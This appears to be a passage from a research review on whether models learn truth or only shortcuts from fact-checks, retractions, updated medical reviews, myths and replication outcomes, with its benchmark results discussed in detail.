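Schuster and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving more weight in training to claims that contained a giveaway phrase but had an unexpected label. BERT's accuracy rose to 61.6% on the new pairs but fell by 1.6 points on ordinary pairs. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) compared later methods, the best of which reached 66.3% on the rebalanced set. It seems hard to make a classifier use the evidence once it has an easy clue that works on most of its training data.

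### Real fact-checks

Real claims give weaker clues to the verdict. In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) trained classifiers on claims rated by the American fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact. The table shows how often the classifiers given only the claim chose the exact rating.

| | Snopes | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,069 | 13,581 |
| Possible ratings | 5 | 6 |
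| Always choosing the most common rating | 64.3% | 19.8% |
| Random forest using word frequencies | 47.3% | 25.4% |
| BERT | 53.3% | 27.5% |

On Snopes, always answering "false" would have been 11 points more accurate than BERT. This comparison is a little unfair, because Hansen and colleagues tuned their models partly for macro-F1, a score that gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones. BERT's macro-F1 was 0.31, about twice the score for always answering "false", so it did learn something from the wording. On PolitiFact, BERT was about eight points more accurate than always guessing the most common rating. But with the six ratings merged into false, half-true and true, its accuracy was about 50%, compared with 47% for always answering "false".

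The classifiers also did not transfer well between fact-checking sites. BERT trained on Snopes claims had mostly learned that Snopes tends to rate claims false. When it judged PolitiFact claims, it put 85.4% of the false ones in the false group but only 4.5% of the true ones in the true group.

Results are similar on a newer dataset, AVeriTeC, which contains political and social media claims from fact-checking websites. Nearly 60% of its training claims are labelled "refuted". *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) found that the best classifier trained on the claims alone was right 57.5% of the time. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 55.2%. So the contradiction pattern is easy to learn, and most of it comes from checkers usually rejecting the claims they check.

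The worked example in which knowing the truth saved 0.145 bits assumed that visible features predict verdicts with 95% confidence. None of these results suggests that wording alone is that informative. If the features added nothing to the example's base rate of 90% false verdicts, knowing the truth could save 0.33 bits per verdict. The real figure is probably in between, because an article also names the speaker and the outlet, which Hansen and colleagues left out.

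A model can also predict a verdict from search results about a claim, without seeing the claim itself. Hansen and colleagues gave BERT only the top ten search results for each PolitiFact claim, excluding PolitiFact's own pages. BERT chose the exact rating 35.1% of the time, compared with 28.5% when it also had the claim. Some of the results may have come from other websites that had already reported the verdict. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) separated out such leaked evidence. For Snopes claims without leaked evidence, the claim predicted the verdict better than the search results did.

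### How often fact-checkers say "true"

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports the largest count of verdicts, using *FACTors* (2025), a dataset of English-language fact-checks from 39 organisations. Of 115,952 verdicts, 8% were "true", or 11% including "mostly true". Among organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of "true" verdicts was 1.1%. The overall share of "true" verdicts fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

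Fact-checkers differ a good deal in how often they rate claims true. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that "true" and "mostly true" verdicts made up 28.7% of the total at Snopes and 11.0% at PolitiFact from 2016 to 2022. In the older collection that Hansen and colleagues used, the order is reversed, with 15.8% at Snopes and 33.6% at PolitiFact. The collections cover different periods, and Hansen and colleagues had removed ratings such as "unproven" and "scam". A classifier trained on either collection would therefore learn a base rate that doesn't hold for the other.

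The low share of "true" verdicts depends a lot on which claims the organisations choose. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, rated 73.7% of its claims true. Wack and Warren also collected posts on the social network X that users had asked Grok, the site's AI assistant, to check. Grok gave a clear answer on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Grok's answers are not a reliable standard of truth, but a second AI system that checked a sample of them gave nearly the same overall share.

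If an organisation rates 1.1% of the claims it checks as true, the average uncertainty about whether its next verdict will be "true" is only 0.09 bits, compared with 0.83 bits for Wisconsin Watch. A model that recognises the outlet can therefore predict most organisations' verdicts almost without reading the claim, but it would gain much more from judging claims correctly if it were trained on Wisconsin Watch articles.

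### How often they agree

Lee and colleagues found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked. The two organisations gave the same rating in 69.6% of cases. Most of the 228 differences were minor:

- In 98 cases, the organisations used different rating scales.
- In 59 cases, they focused on different aspects of the claim. Snopes rated it false that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022, while PolitiFact chose "mostly false" because their office budgets had increased.
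- In 57 cases, the claims differed in an important detail.

After allowing for such differences, Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) also reports high agreement among professional fact-checkers. Where users had linked several professional fact-checks to the same post, an average of 97.9% of them matched the majority verdict, compared with 83.1% of notes by volunteers.

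Fact-checkers agree more easily when nearly every claim is false. Two organisations that each rejected a random 92% of claims would agree 85% of the time without reading any of them. Agreement was much lower among three professional fact-checkers hired by Renault and colleagues, who rated 188 posts that users had asked AI assistants about. The three agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, according to Wack and Warren. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier study of the 2016 presidential candidates in which two fact-checkers agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on ambiguous statements.

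The hopeful hypothesis has a problem because verdicts seem to be most consistent on obvious falsehoods, where the contradiction pattern already works well. Verdicts are noisier on ambiguous claims, where a model would need to know more.

### Large models without the evidence

The classifiers above were small and trained on only a few thousand to a few hundred thousand claims. Their results show that a model can learn the contradiction pattern, but a large predictor may also learn more than that. Usmanova and colleagues compared a word-frequency classifier with Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model with no special training on these datasets. Neither was given any evidence.

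| Dataset | Source of claims | Random guessing | Word frequencies | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Fact-checking websites | 27.9% | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| SciFact | Experts writing about biomedical research | 33.4% | 42.7% | 47.0% |
| ClimateCheck | Social media posts on climate | 34.9% | 60.2% | 53.9% |
| ClimateFEVER | Climate claims from journalism and Wikipedia | 24.2% | 39.6% | 24.0% |

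Llama's result on ClimateFEVER looks like the contradiction pattern in a large model. The model labelled over 85% of the claims "refuted", although fewer than 20% had that label, and Usmanova and colleagues think it tends to treat any claim about climate as false. On AVeriTeC, it did slightly better than word frequencies alone and than always answering "refuted".

Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, did considerably better. It judged 81.0% of a sample of 63 AVeriTeC claims correctly without evidence and 87.3% with evidence selected by human annotators, a difference of only four claims. The margin of error is about ten points either way because the sample is so small, but 81.0% is still well above the expected score for always answering "refuted".

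Opus's score may come from relevant facts it learned in training, or from verdicts it memorized because the original fact-checks were in its training data. Memorization is quite possible, since AVeriTeC first appeared in 2023. Opus may also detect the contradiction pattern better than small classifiers do, which would raise its score. Usmanova and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations, because they wanted to know how much the evidence helps.

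In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o was 72.6% accurate on claims from before its training cutoff and 80.5% accurate on later ones. The older GPT-3.5 had a larger gain, from 66.1% to 79.8%. Memorised verdicts should raise accuracy on the earlier claims, so they cannot explain these gains. A change in the claims could explain them. If a larger share of the later claims were false, a model that tends to answer "false" would score higher on them even if it were no better at telling true claims from false ones.

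*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims whose fact-checks appeared after the models' cutoffs and found that a model could often judge them from earlier information, sometimes by combining several facts. A model that does this is using knowledge of the world, as the hopeful hypothesis predicts, but it may not have gained that knowledge from corrections.

Accuracy also depends on how often a model gives a verdict. When Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to check claims directly in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, it answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of them. It also sometimes refused to write documents supporting claims it rated false. A low score when no evidence is supplied can therefore reflect abstention rather than a lack of knowledge.

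### Separating wording from knowledge

To test whether their claim-only results came from knowledge of the world, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on FEVER claims twice. The first version started with word vectors learned from a large body of text, which gave it some information about, for instance, which places belong together. The second started with random vectors. The first reached 57.3% accuracy and the second 54.1%, so most of the advantage over the 33.3% baseline did not depend on prior knowledge. But word vectors contain very little knowledge compared with a modern language model, whose knowledge can't simply be removed to repeat the experiment.

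A better test for a large model is to reverse a claim's truth by changing one word. *CREAK* (2021), a dataset of claims that require factual knowledge and common sense, includes the false claim that one can drive from La Jolla to New York City in less than two hours. Replacing "hours" with "weeks" makes it true. The two sentences have the same topic and nearly the same style, so a model that uses only these features will give both the same verdict and get exactly one right.

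Suppose a model knows the answer for a fraction k of such pairs and judges the rest by style. It gets both claims right in a fraction k of the pairs, while its accuracy on single claims is

k + (1 − k)/2

An accuracy of 75% on single claims then means the model can answer only half of the pairs without guessing. If a pair counts as correct only when both verdicts are right, the share of correct pairs is k.

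A test of knowledge has to use labels that match the real world. FEVER's rebalanced test set is unsuitable because its labels depend on the accompanying evidence, some of which is invented. For example, "Tim Roth is an English actor" is refuted in one of its pairs, so a model that knew everything about Tim Roth would still score 50% from the claims alone. CREAK has a contrast set for testing models on altered claims. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) reports that it contains 500 claims, exactly half of them true.

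The altered word must not itself reveal which version is false. If the false version always contains "not", a classifier can learn that, as classifiers did with FEVER. It is harder to control for how often people write each version. "Tim Roth is an English actor" is probably more common than "Tim Roth is an American actor", so a model could choose correctly just by picking the more common statement. Pairs about popular misconceptions help because people may state the false version more often than the true one.

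Wikipedia edits offer another way to keep the wording fixed while the facts change. For *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021), annotators wrote pairs of claims based on factual revisions to Wikipedia sentences. The old sentence supports one claim and refutes the other, and the new sentence does the reverse. If an article updates its count of coronavirus cases, the claim "there are more than z confirmed cases" can go from false to true. Schuster and colleagues also give the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to win a Wimbledon title, which was true until July 2019. A classifier that saw only the claim would have counted the phrase "failed to" against it both before and after that date.

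Researchers can also test a model by changing a story's style while keeping its facts. A model that tracks truth should give the same verdict when a sensational story is rewritten in sober language. According to *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), earlier researchers had language models rewrite fake news in the style of reputable outlets, and the F1 scores of leading detectors fell by up to 38%, so those detectors had clearly relied on style. The same test on a large model would be more informative if it also included true stories rewritten in a sensational style, because it would then be easy to identify a model that simply trusted every rewritten story more.

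## Released models on retracted papers, reversed medical advice and common myths

Ordinary training text contains many errors alongside their corrections. Copies of an article stay online after its retraction, old medical reviews stay online after they are updated, and some pages repeat myths that others debunk. Researchers can ask a released model a question and see which version it gives. This test uses real corrections, but the researchers usually don't know how many copies of each version the model was trained on, and the developer's later training may have changed the answers.

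### Papers that journals have withdrawn

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini in September 2024. From 56,705 retracted or disputed articles, they selected those with the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, because these retractions were the most likely to be covered in a model's training data. This left 217 articles with usable abstracts. They gave the model each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the research quality on the scale used in Britain's national research assessment.

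None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Of the articles, 73% had an average rating between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). The October 2023 training cutoff explains very little of this, since only eight articles first drew serious criticism after that date.

The researchers accidentally gave the model two articles with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and these averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. So the model could use a retraction notice in the prompt, but it didn't recall retractions from its training.

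However, a model asked to rate an article hasn't been asked whether the article was retracted. In a second test, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out articles retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations. About two-thirds of the answers were positive. The model called the claim true or probably true in 43.8% of answers, said research supported it in 9.5% and called it partly true in 13.0%. It called the claim false in only 1.1%.

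The two-thirds figure is not an error rate, because a retraction withdraws the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, and other research may support it. The test also had no comparable claims from sound articles, so it can't show whether retractions made the model any less likely to endorse a claim. But at least one of the claims, that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, was plainly wrong. The species was based on a single forged fossil, and the journal had retracted the article in 2012.

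For five claims, three of them about COVID-19, all ten of the model's answers expressed doubt. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the model either was trained on a lot of text about these subjects or acquired safeguards for major public health issues. The doubt would come from corrections in the training text only if the first explanation is right.

### Asking about the retraction directly

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, directly asked three models running without web access whether 161 of the same prominent articles had been retracted. All had been retracted before October 2023 and at least nine months before any of the models' training cutoffs. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the articles as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

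These rates are low, but far above the models' rate of false alarms. Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals published by MDPI. Given only titles and abstracts, they wrongly reported a retraction 28 times in about 49,000 usable answers. They therefore reported a retraction about 260 times as often for a retracted article as for an unretracted one.

The comparison probably makes the models look better than they are, because the retracted articles were famous and often controversial, and most of the MDPI articles were neither. Famous articles that are still in good standing would make a better control. All three models identified the same 14 retracted articles. If their answers had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about half an article. Thelwall infers that the models had learned something about these articles from overlapping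 training data. They could have learned about the retractions themselves, or learned which findings sound too good to be true.

The models' explanations suggest that they retained little detail. Gemma correctly reported the retraction of a paper on superconductivity near room temperature, but attributed it to fabricated data and doubts about reproducibility. According to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing, and others had questioned its electrical data. When the models wrongly claimed that a paper had been retracted, they sometimes invented a notice, including a journal and volume number.

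The models' answers about retraction also didn't seem to be based on the quality of the research. In a follow-up test, Thelwall gave them full articles from the same journals and asked whether each contained clear errors of method. Gemma flagged 97% to 100% of the articles in every journal, and GPT OSS flagged 58% to 95%. A model that flagged almost every article could hardly have used those errors to pick out the few it called retracted.

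### Copies without a notice

Retractions could be hard to learn because retracted findings keep circulating. Thelwall points out that readers still find archived copies and Wikipedia pages that lack any warning. Earlier research that Thelwall and colleagues cite found that retractions reduce new citations, but that most of the remaining ones are positive. A model is therefore trained on many texts that present the finding as established fact, and perhaps on an occasional retraction notice. How often each appears is unknown for these models because their developers have not released the training data.

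The prompt may make this worse. A title and abstract without the word "Retracted" look just like one of the unmarked copies, and a model trained on many such copies will rarely have seen a retraction notice come next. Answers that denied a retraction often gave as the reason that the supplied text didn't mention one. These answers may have been about the prompt, so the figures of 12% to 18% could understate what the models had learned. Thelwall also suggests that a model may store information about a retraction that the title and abstract don't retrieve.

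Marking every copy might not solve the problem. In finetuning experiments, Slocum and colleagues found that warnings at the top of false documents did little to stop models from learning plausible falsehoods.

### Judging a paper by its author

An experiment on a single author's papers shows more directly how a model can use the contradiction pattern. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the German researcher with the most retractions in Retraction Watch's ranking. Another 50 were his unretracted papers, and the other 32 were by different researchers named J. Boldt.

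On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other researchers named Boldt. If the chatbots had relied only on knowledge of which papers had been retracted, the two error rates should have been about equal.

A predictor can reasonably use the author's record, since a paper by someone with many retractions is more likely than most to be retracted, but this is still a judgement about the source. Comparing the 18% with the exact share of Boldt's retracted papers that the chatbots flagged would show how much they knew beyond the author's record, but Retraction Watch gives that share only as less than half.

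Some of these chatbots can search the web, so a correct answer might have come from a search rather than from training. When Metze and colleagues asked seven of the chatbots again three months later, some now called papers "worth double-checking" instead of saying whether a journal had retracted them.

### Medical advice that changed

An updated medical review can strengthen a claim as well as weaken it, so a model tested on these reviews, unlike one tested on retraction notices, can't do well just by rejecting everything. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that collects and assesses the studies on a medical question and updates many of its conclusions as evidence arrives.

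The researchers turned 16,501 review abstracts from 2000 to January 2024 into questions with one of three answers: "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The answer changed for 512 of the 1,535 questions that had more than one review. In 2011, for example, a review concluded that larger trials were needed to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 version found that they may, though the benefit may be small.

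Eight models answered the 512 questions without seeing the reviews. The table compares their answers with the old and the new conclusions, using macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Macro-F1 with old answers | Macro-F1 with new answers | Share of answers matching the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
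| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge, but the table only weakly supports this. Choosing at random among the three answers would match the old one a third of the time and score about 33 on either set, so the models were close to guessing. They scored somewhat better on the full collection, between 36.5 and 45.7.

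A tendency to favor one answer regardless of the question could also produce most of the differences between the columns. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite answer, so a model that always answered "supported" would score 4.8 points higher on the new answers than the old ones, and a model that always answered "not enough information" would score 5.2 points lower. Every difference in the table is within that range except Llama's 7.4-point advantage on the new answers. Questions whose answers changed directly from "supported" to "refuted", or the reverse, would give a cleaner test.

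Vladika and colleagues do have other evidence. They read a large number of the explanations and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong answer, and that the models often cited reviews many years old. On the full collection, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' cutoffs were all in 2023, too late to account for a decline that began so much earlier. However, the questions in newer reviews may simply be narrower.

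### Counting reviews in an open corpus

One of the eight models, OLMo 2, has public training data, so the researchers could search it for the title of each review. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily with the year of publication. Older reviews have had longer to spread across the web. OLMo 2's answers fitted the new conclusions 3.9 points better than the old ones, although the old ones should have fitted better if the model simply repeated whatever was most common in its training data. The difference is too small to show that it had learned from the updates, given how much an answering habit can contribute.

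The count is also a limited measure of errors against corrections, because it records mentions of a title rather than the page's conclusion about the treatment, and an updated review can keep its old title. Estimating the ratio properly would require reading a sample of the matching pages and recording each page's conclusion.

BioMistral and PMC-LLaMA were further trained on biomedical papers, but their answers still matched the old conclusions slightly better than the new ones. Additional papers contain outdated findings as well as updates. Adding the first search result from PubMed, a database of medical publications, improved the answers more than the extra training did. A chatbot with a search tool can therefore give current advice that its parameters don't contain.

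### Common myths in 2021

Corrections of popular myths may be as common in the training text as the myths themselves. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the benchmark that Joshi and colleagues later used for their finetuning experiments. Its 817 questions span 38 categories and include one about what happens if you smash a mirror. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to provoke "imitative falsehoods", false answers that the training objective rewards because people often write them.

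The best model tested, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with web access. Larger models usually did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you break a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but useless answer about glass reflecting light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

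The small models did better partly because they gave such empty answers, and the scoring counted "No comment" as truthful. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose between given answers and could not evade the question. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference, so the form of the questions was not the main problem.

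Lin and colleagues had expected this. A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it should make fewer arithmetic mistakes and more of the mistakes that people commonly make. This argument is incomplete, because people also write debunkings, and a larger model should fit those more closely too. Whether a model repeats a myth or debunks it depends on what kind of text it infers the question comes from. Lin and colleagues also selected questions that were hard for GPT-3 in particular. They removed the ones it consistently got right from a first batch, which left 437, and then drew on that experience to write 380 more.

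### Why later models do better

Larger models no longer do worse on TruthfulQA. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), the benchmark's creators report that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably close to human performance on a new two-answer version. The old trend has apparently ended even for base models, which have had only the initial training on text, but the creators are unsure how these models would do in rigorous tests on the new version or on the original task of writing an answer.

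Base models are more useful for judging the effect of correction text, because released chatbots also go through post-training, in which developers train them on preferred answers. On TruthfulQA, base models still score well below chatbots that do about as well on general tests. The benchmark's creators attribute this gap to post-training that makes models more truthful, and note that developers may have used TruthfulQA, or questions like it, while designing that training. A chatbot's score is therefore weak evidence of the effect of predicting fact-checks.

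Memorised questions may also contribute. The benchmark has been public since 2021, with true and false answers marked, so a copy in the training data is itself correction text, although it helps mainly with those 817 questions. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* and found that some public base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Base models can therefore be contaminated too.

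*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that post-training can bring back the effect of leaked questions, raising scores by up to 4 points. With finetuning on example answers, scores rose almost only on the leaked benchmarks. These experiments used mathematics and programming problems, so the size of the effect on TruthfulQA is unknown, but 4 points would explain only a small part of the improvement on that benchmark since 2021.

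### Passing without reading the question

TruthfulQA also contains clues like those in FEVER. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) found that simple rules could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. One weakness was that several wrong options were often rewordings of each other, so a test-taker could look for the odd one out. The creators' two-answer version removes this clue. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on it than on the original, which suggests that the models hadn't relied on the extra options.

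Other clues remain. *Judging by the cover* (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer, including its length, its hedging and whether it begins with a negation. In the two-answer version, the classifier picked the true answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the question. A quarter of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

These clues matter most when a model trains on the benchmark. The researchers had a language model generate new questions in which the false answer had the features of a typical true one, and checked them by hand. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained as a classifier on TruthfulQA, was right on 26.7% of these questions, much worse than guessing. After training on 476 of the 790 answer pairs, selected to remove the clues, it reached 45.0%. This strengthens the suspicion that Alpaca improved after finetuning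 on TruthfulQA largely because it learned to contradict the question.

Ordinary models don't necessarily get their scores this way. On the 476 selected pairs, 14 open models ranked in nearly the same order as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.915. The differences between good and bad models on TruthfulQA are therefore mostly not due to these six features.

### Fifty myths from psychology

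Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models about 50 myths from a different source, a 2009 book that debunks popular psychology, including the claim that stress is the primary cause of ulcers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22%, and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The comparison figures for humans were 51% and 63%.

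Every statement counts as false, as in the test by Raza and colleagues, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The statements also come from a book of famous myths, and a model could have learned that they are known as myths without knowing any psychology. Koopman and Zuccon can't tell whether the training data contained more refutations than endorsements, because the developers don't disclose it. They propose testing this by training a model on controlled amounts of each.

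In their other experiments, the models' answers varied with the surrounding text. Models accepted more myths when the user claimed to believe them and fewer when the user was sceptical. The researchers then had each model write a short passage supporting or refuting each myth and included it with the question. After the refutations, only GPT-4o still accepted any myths (8%). After the supporting passages, Llama 3.3 accepted 65%, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, but Llama 4 accepted only 4%.

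So the models had learned both the myth and its refutation well enough to write either. Correction text gives models like these a correct answer that the right prompt or later training can bring out, but it doesn't remove the false one.

### When a model corrects itself

A model may also fail to correct its own mistake even when it has the knowledge to do so. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They asked, for instance, for a politician born in New York City, and collected wrong answers such as Hillary Clinton. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's response to a separate question contradicted it, in this case by giving Clinton's correct birthplace. Then they put the wrong answer back after the original question and let the model continue writing.

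The models seldom withdrew their answers. On questions of this type, Llama withdrew 25.8% of its wrong answers, OLMo 13.2% and Qwen 11.2%. On questions asking for the child of a named parent, the rates were 14.8% for Llama, 1.5% for OLMo and 2.9% for Qwen. The answers they did withdraw were usually wrong.

One reason is that the text often ends too soon. Llama stopped immediately after the answer on 74% of the first type of question. Adding "is" after the answer, so that it had to continue, raised its withdrawal rate to 57.4% on these questions but made no improvement on the questions about parents.

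To look for a deeper cause, Yang and Jia trained probes on the models' activations, using correct and incorrect answers to unrelated quiz questions. They call the probe's output the model's internal belief about an answer. This output was a poor predictor of whether answers in the new test were correct, but a much better predictor of whether the model would withdraw them. When the model generated wrong answers, its activations often resembled those for correct ones, even though it could supply the contradicting fact when asked separately.

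The researchers then changed this internal state directly. Shifting the activations toward "incorrect" made the models withdraw more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones, while shifting them toward "correct" almost eliminated withdrawals. With "is" added, the shift toward "incorrect" led Llama to withdraw 97.2% of its wrong answers on the first type of question, but about half of all the answers it withdrew were right. The models therefore withdraw answers according to this internal state even when it is wrong.

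Finetuning improved the signal. Yang and Jia finetuned Llama on its own answers, each followed by "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", whichever was true. On new questions of the same types, it then rejected 84.5% of wrong answers about birthplaces and professions and 90.3% of those about parents. Of the answers it rejected, between 78% and 90% were wrong. The original probes also separated right from wrong answers better than before, so the model had apparently learned more than new wording.

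Like a rebuttal, these training texts give the claim first and then the verdict. Unlike the corrections that Raza and colleagues used, they include both positive and negative verdicts, and the wrong answers were plausible to the model itself. The facts needed to check each answer were also already in the model. Fact-checks on the web seldom offer such favourable conditions. Yang and Jia also tested the finetuned model only on the kinds of question it was trained on.

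## Disputes settled after a model's training data ends

A model can't have memorised the outcome of a dispute settled after its training data ended. If it regularly favours the side that later won, it must be relying either on what it learned about the subject or on general patterns in the kinds of claims that fail.

A verdict reached after the training data ends doesn't separate these two explanations. If accepted views usually survive, a model can score well just by siding with them, so most of the information comes from cases where the accepted view was overturned, like the mismatched claims among fact-checks. A good test therefore pairs each unpopular claim that was upheld with one that looked equally doubtful and was rejected, which existing studies do only in part.

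### Results the model has not read

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) introduced BrainBench, which uses abstracts from *The Journal of Neuroscience*. Each test case pairs a recent abstract with a copy that reports a substantially different result. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* lists changes such as turning "decreases" into "increases" or swapping the roles of brain regions. The test-taker has to pick the original. A language model can do this by assigning the original a higher probability, so the test also suits base models.

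According to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, language models were right 81.4% of the time and human experts 63.4%. The best fifth of the experts reached 66.2%. The models included Galactica, Falcon and Llama 2, which are all old now.

Both versions of the abstract share a topic and a style, so a model can't succeed just by rejecting a certain kind of claim. But the opening sentences can hint at the outcome, because neuroscientists write them after they have the results. The person or model that altered the abstract may also have left traces. The correct answer is whatever the journal printed, so a model gets credit for predicting a finding even if it later turns out to be wrong.

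*SciPredict* (2026) is a harder test, with 405 tasks from recent studies in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right about 20% of the time, which isn't comparable with BrainBench's 81.4% because BrainBench offers only two options. They were no more accurate when they were confident. Human experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. A model that was weighing evidence should be more accurate, and more confident, where the evidence is stronger.

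*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers. This score is hard to interpret because the model may have been trained on the papers published before its cutoff. Only its answers about later papers count as predictions.

### Which findings replicate

Researchers replicate a study by asking the same question with new data. The result serves as a verdict on the published claim, and about half the time it is negative. Fact-checkers reject nearly every claim they check, so replications provide a much more balanced set of verdicts.

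The largest recent set of replication results comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences replicated. Two groups of human forecasters predicted the outcomes with 76% and 78% accuracy on their best measures, while three automated methods were not consistently effective.

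*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes how these methods failed. Their designers built them to predict experts' assessments. They matched the distribution of those assessments modestly well but could not tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. They resemble a poor version of the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues worried about. The human forecasters were right about three-quarters of the time, so a system that accurately imitated each of their judgements would have done well too.

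The Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit that promotes open research, then ran a public competition. Teams received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect.) They could use language models or any other automated method. Each prediction was a probability of successful replication, and the organisers scored it with the Brier score, the average of

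(prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and a constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25. The first-round outcomes were not public when the teams made their predictions, as Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) explains.

| Round | Claims scored | Teams beating 0.25 | Claims that replicated | Gap between top- and bottom-rated fifths |
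|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 52% | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 55% | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 46% | 32 points |

The last column compares replication rates. In the second round, about 78% of the claims that the teams rated highest replicated, against about 33% of those they rated lowest. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a later preprint, reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63% between the first two rounds. It also reports that the best models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict whether these claims would replicate, depending on the comparison.

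The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* notes that the improvement followed the release of the first-round outcomes for training. The systems may therefore have learned something from these 132 successful and failed replications that they had not learned from hundreds of outcomes from older projects. But the improvement may also have come from changes in the teams and their methods, since seven of the fifteen teams were new and returning teams had time to improve their methods.

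The third round is a stricter test because its claims came from a different project, on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* shows that the systems still separated the two groups of claims but were too confident about the claims they rated most likely to replicate. Their predictions may have reflected the higher replication rate of the earlier rounds. A fifth of the 41 claims is only about eight, so the 32-point gap is uncertain.

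A simple rule may explain much of this success. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, used only the test statistics of the original studies. They estimated how large the true effects in a field usually are from the statistics across the whole field, and used that to estimate how often a finding with a given p-value should replicate. For a p-value of 0.05 and a replication of the same size, the estimated rate was 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% in experimental social science. On 70 studies that scientists had also bet on in prediction markets, the formula scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220, after adjusting for the size of the actual replications. The formula did better in economics, the markets did better in social science, and the two tied in psychology.

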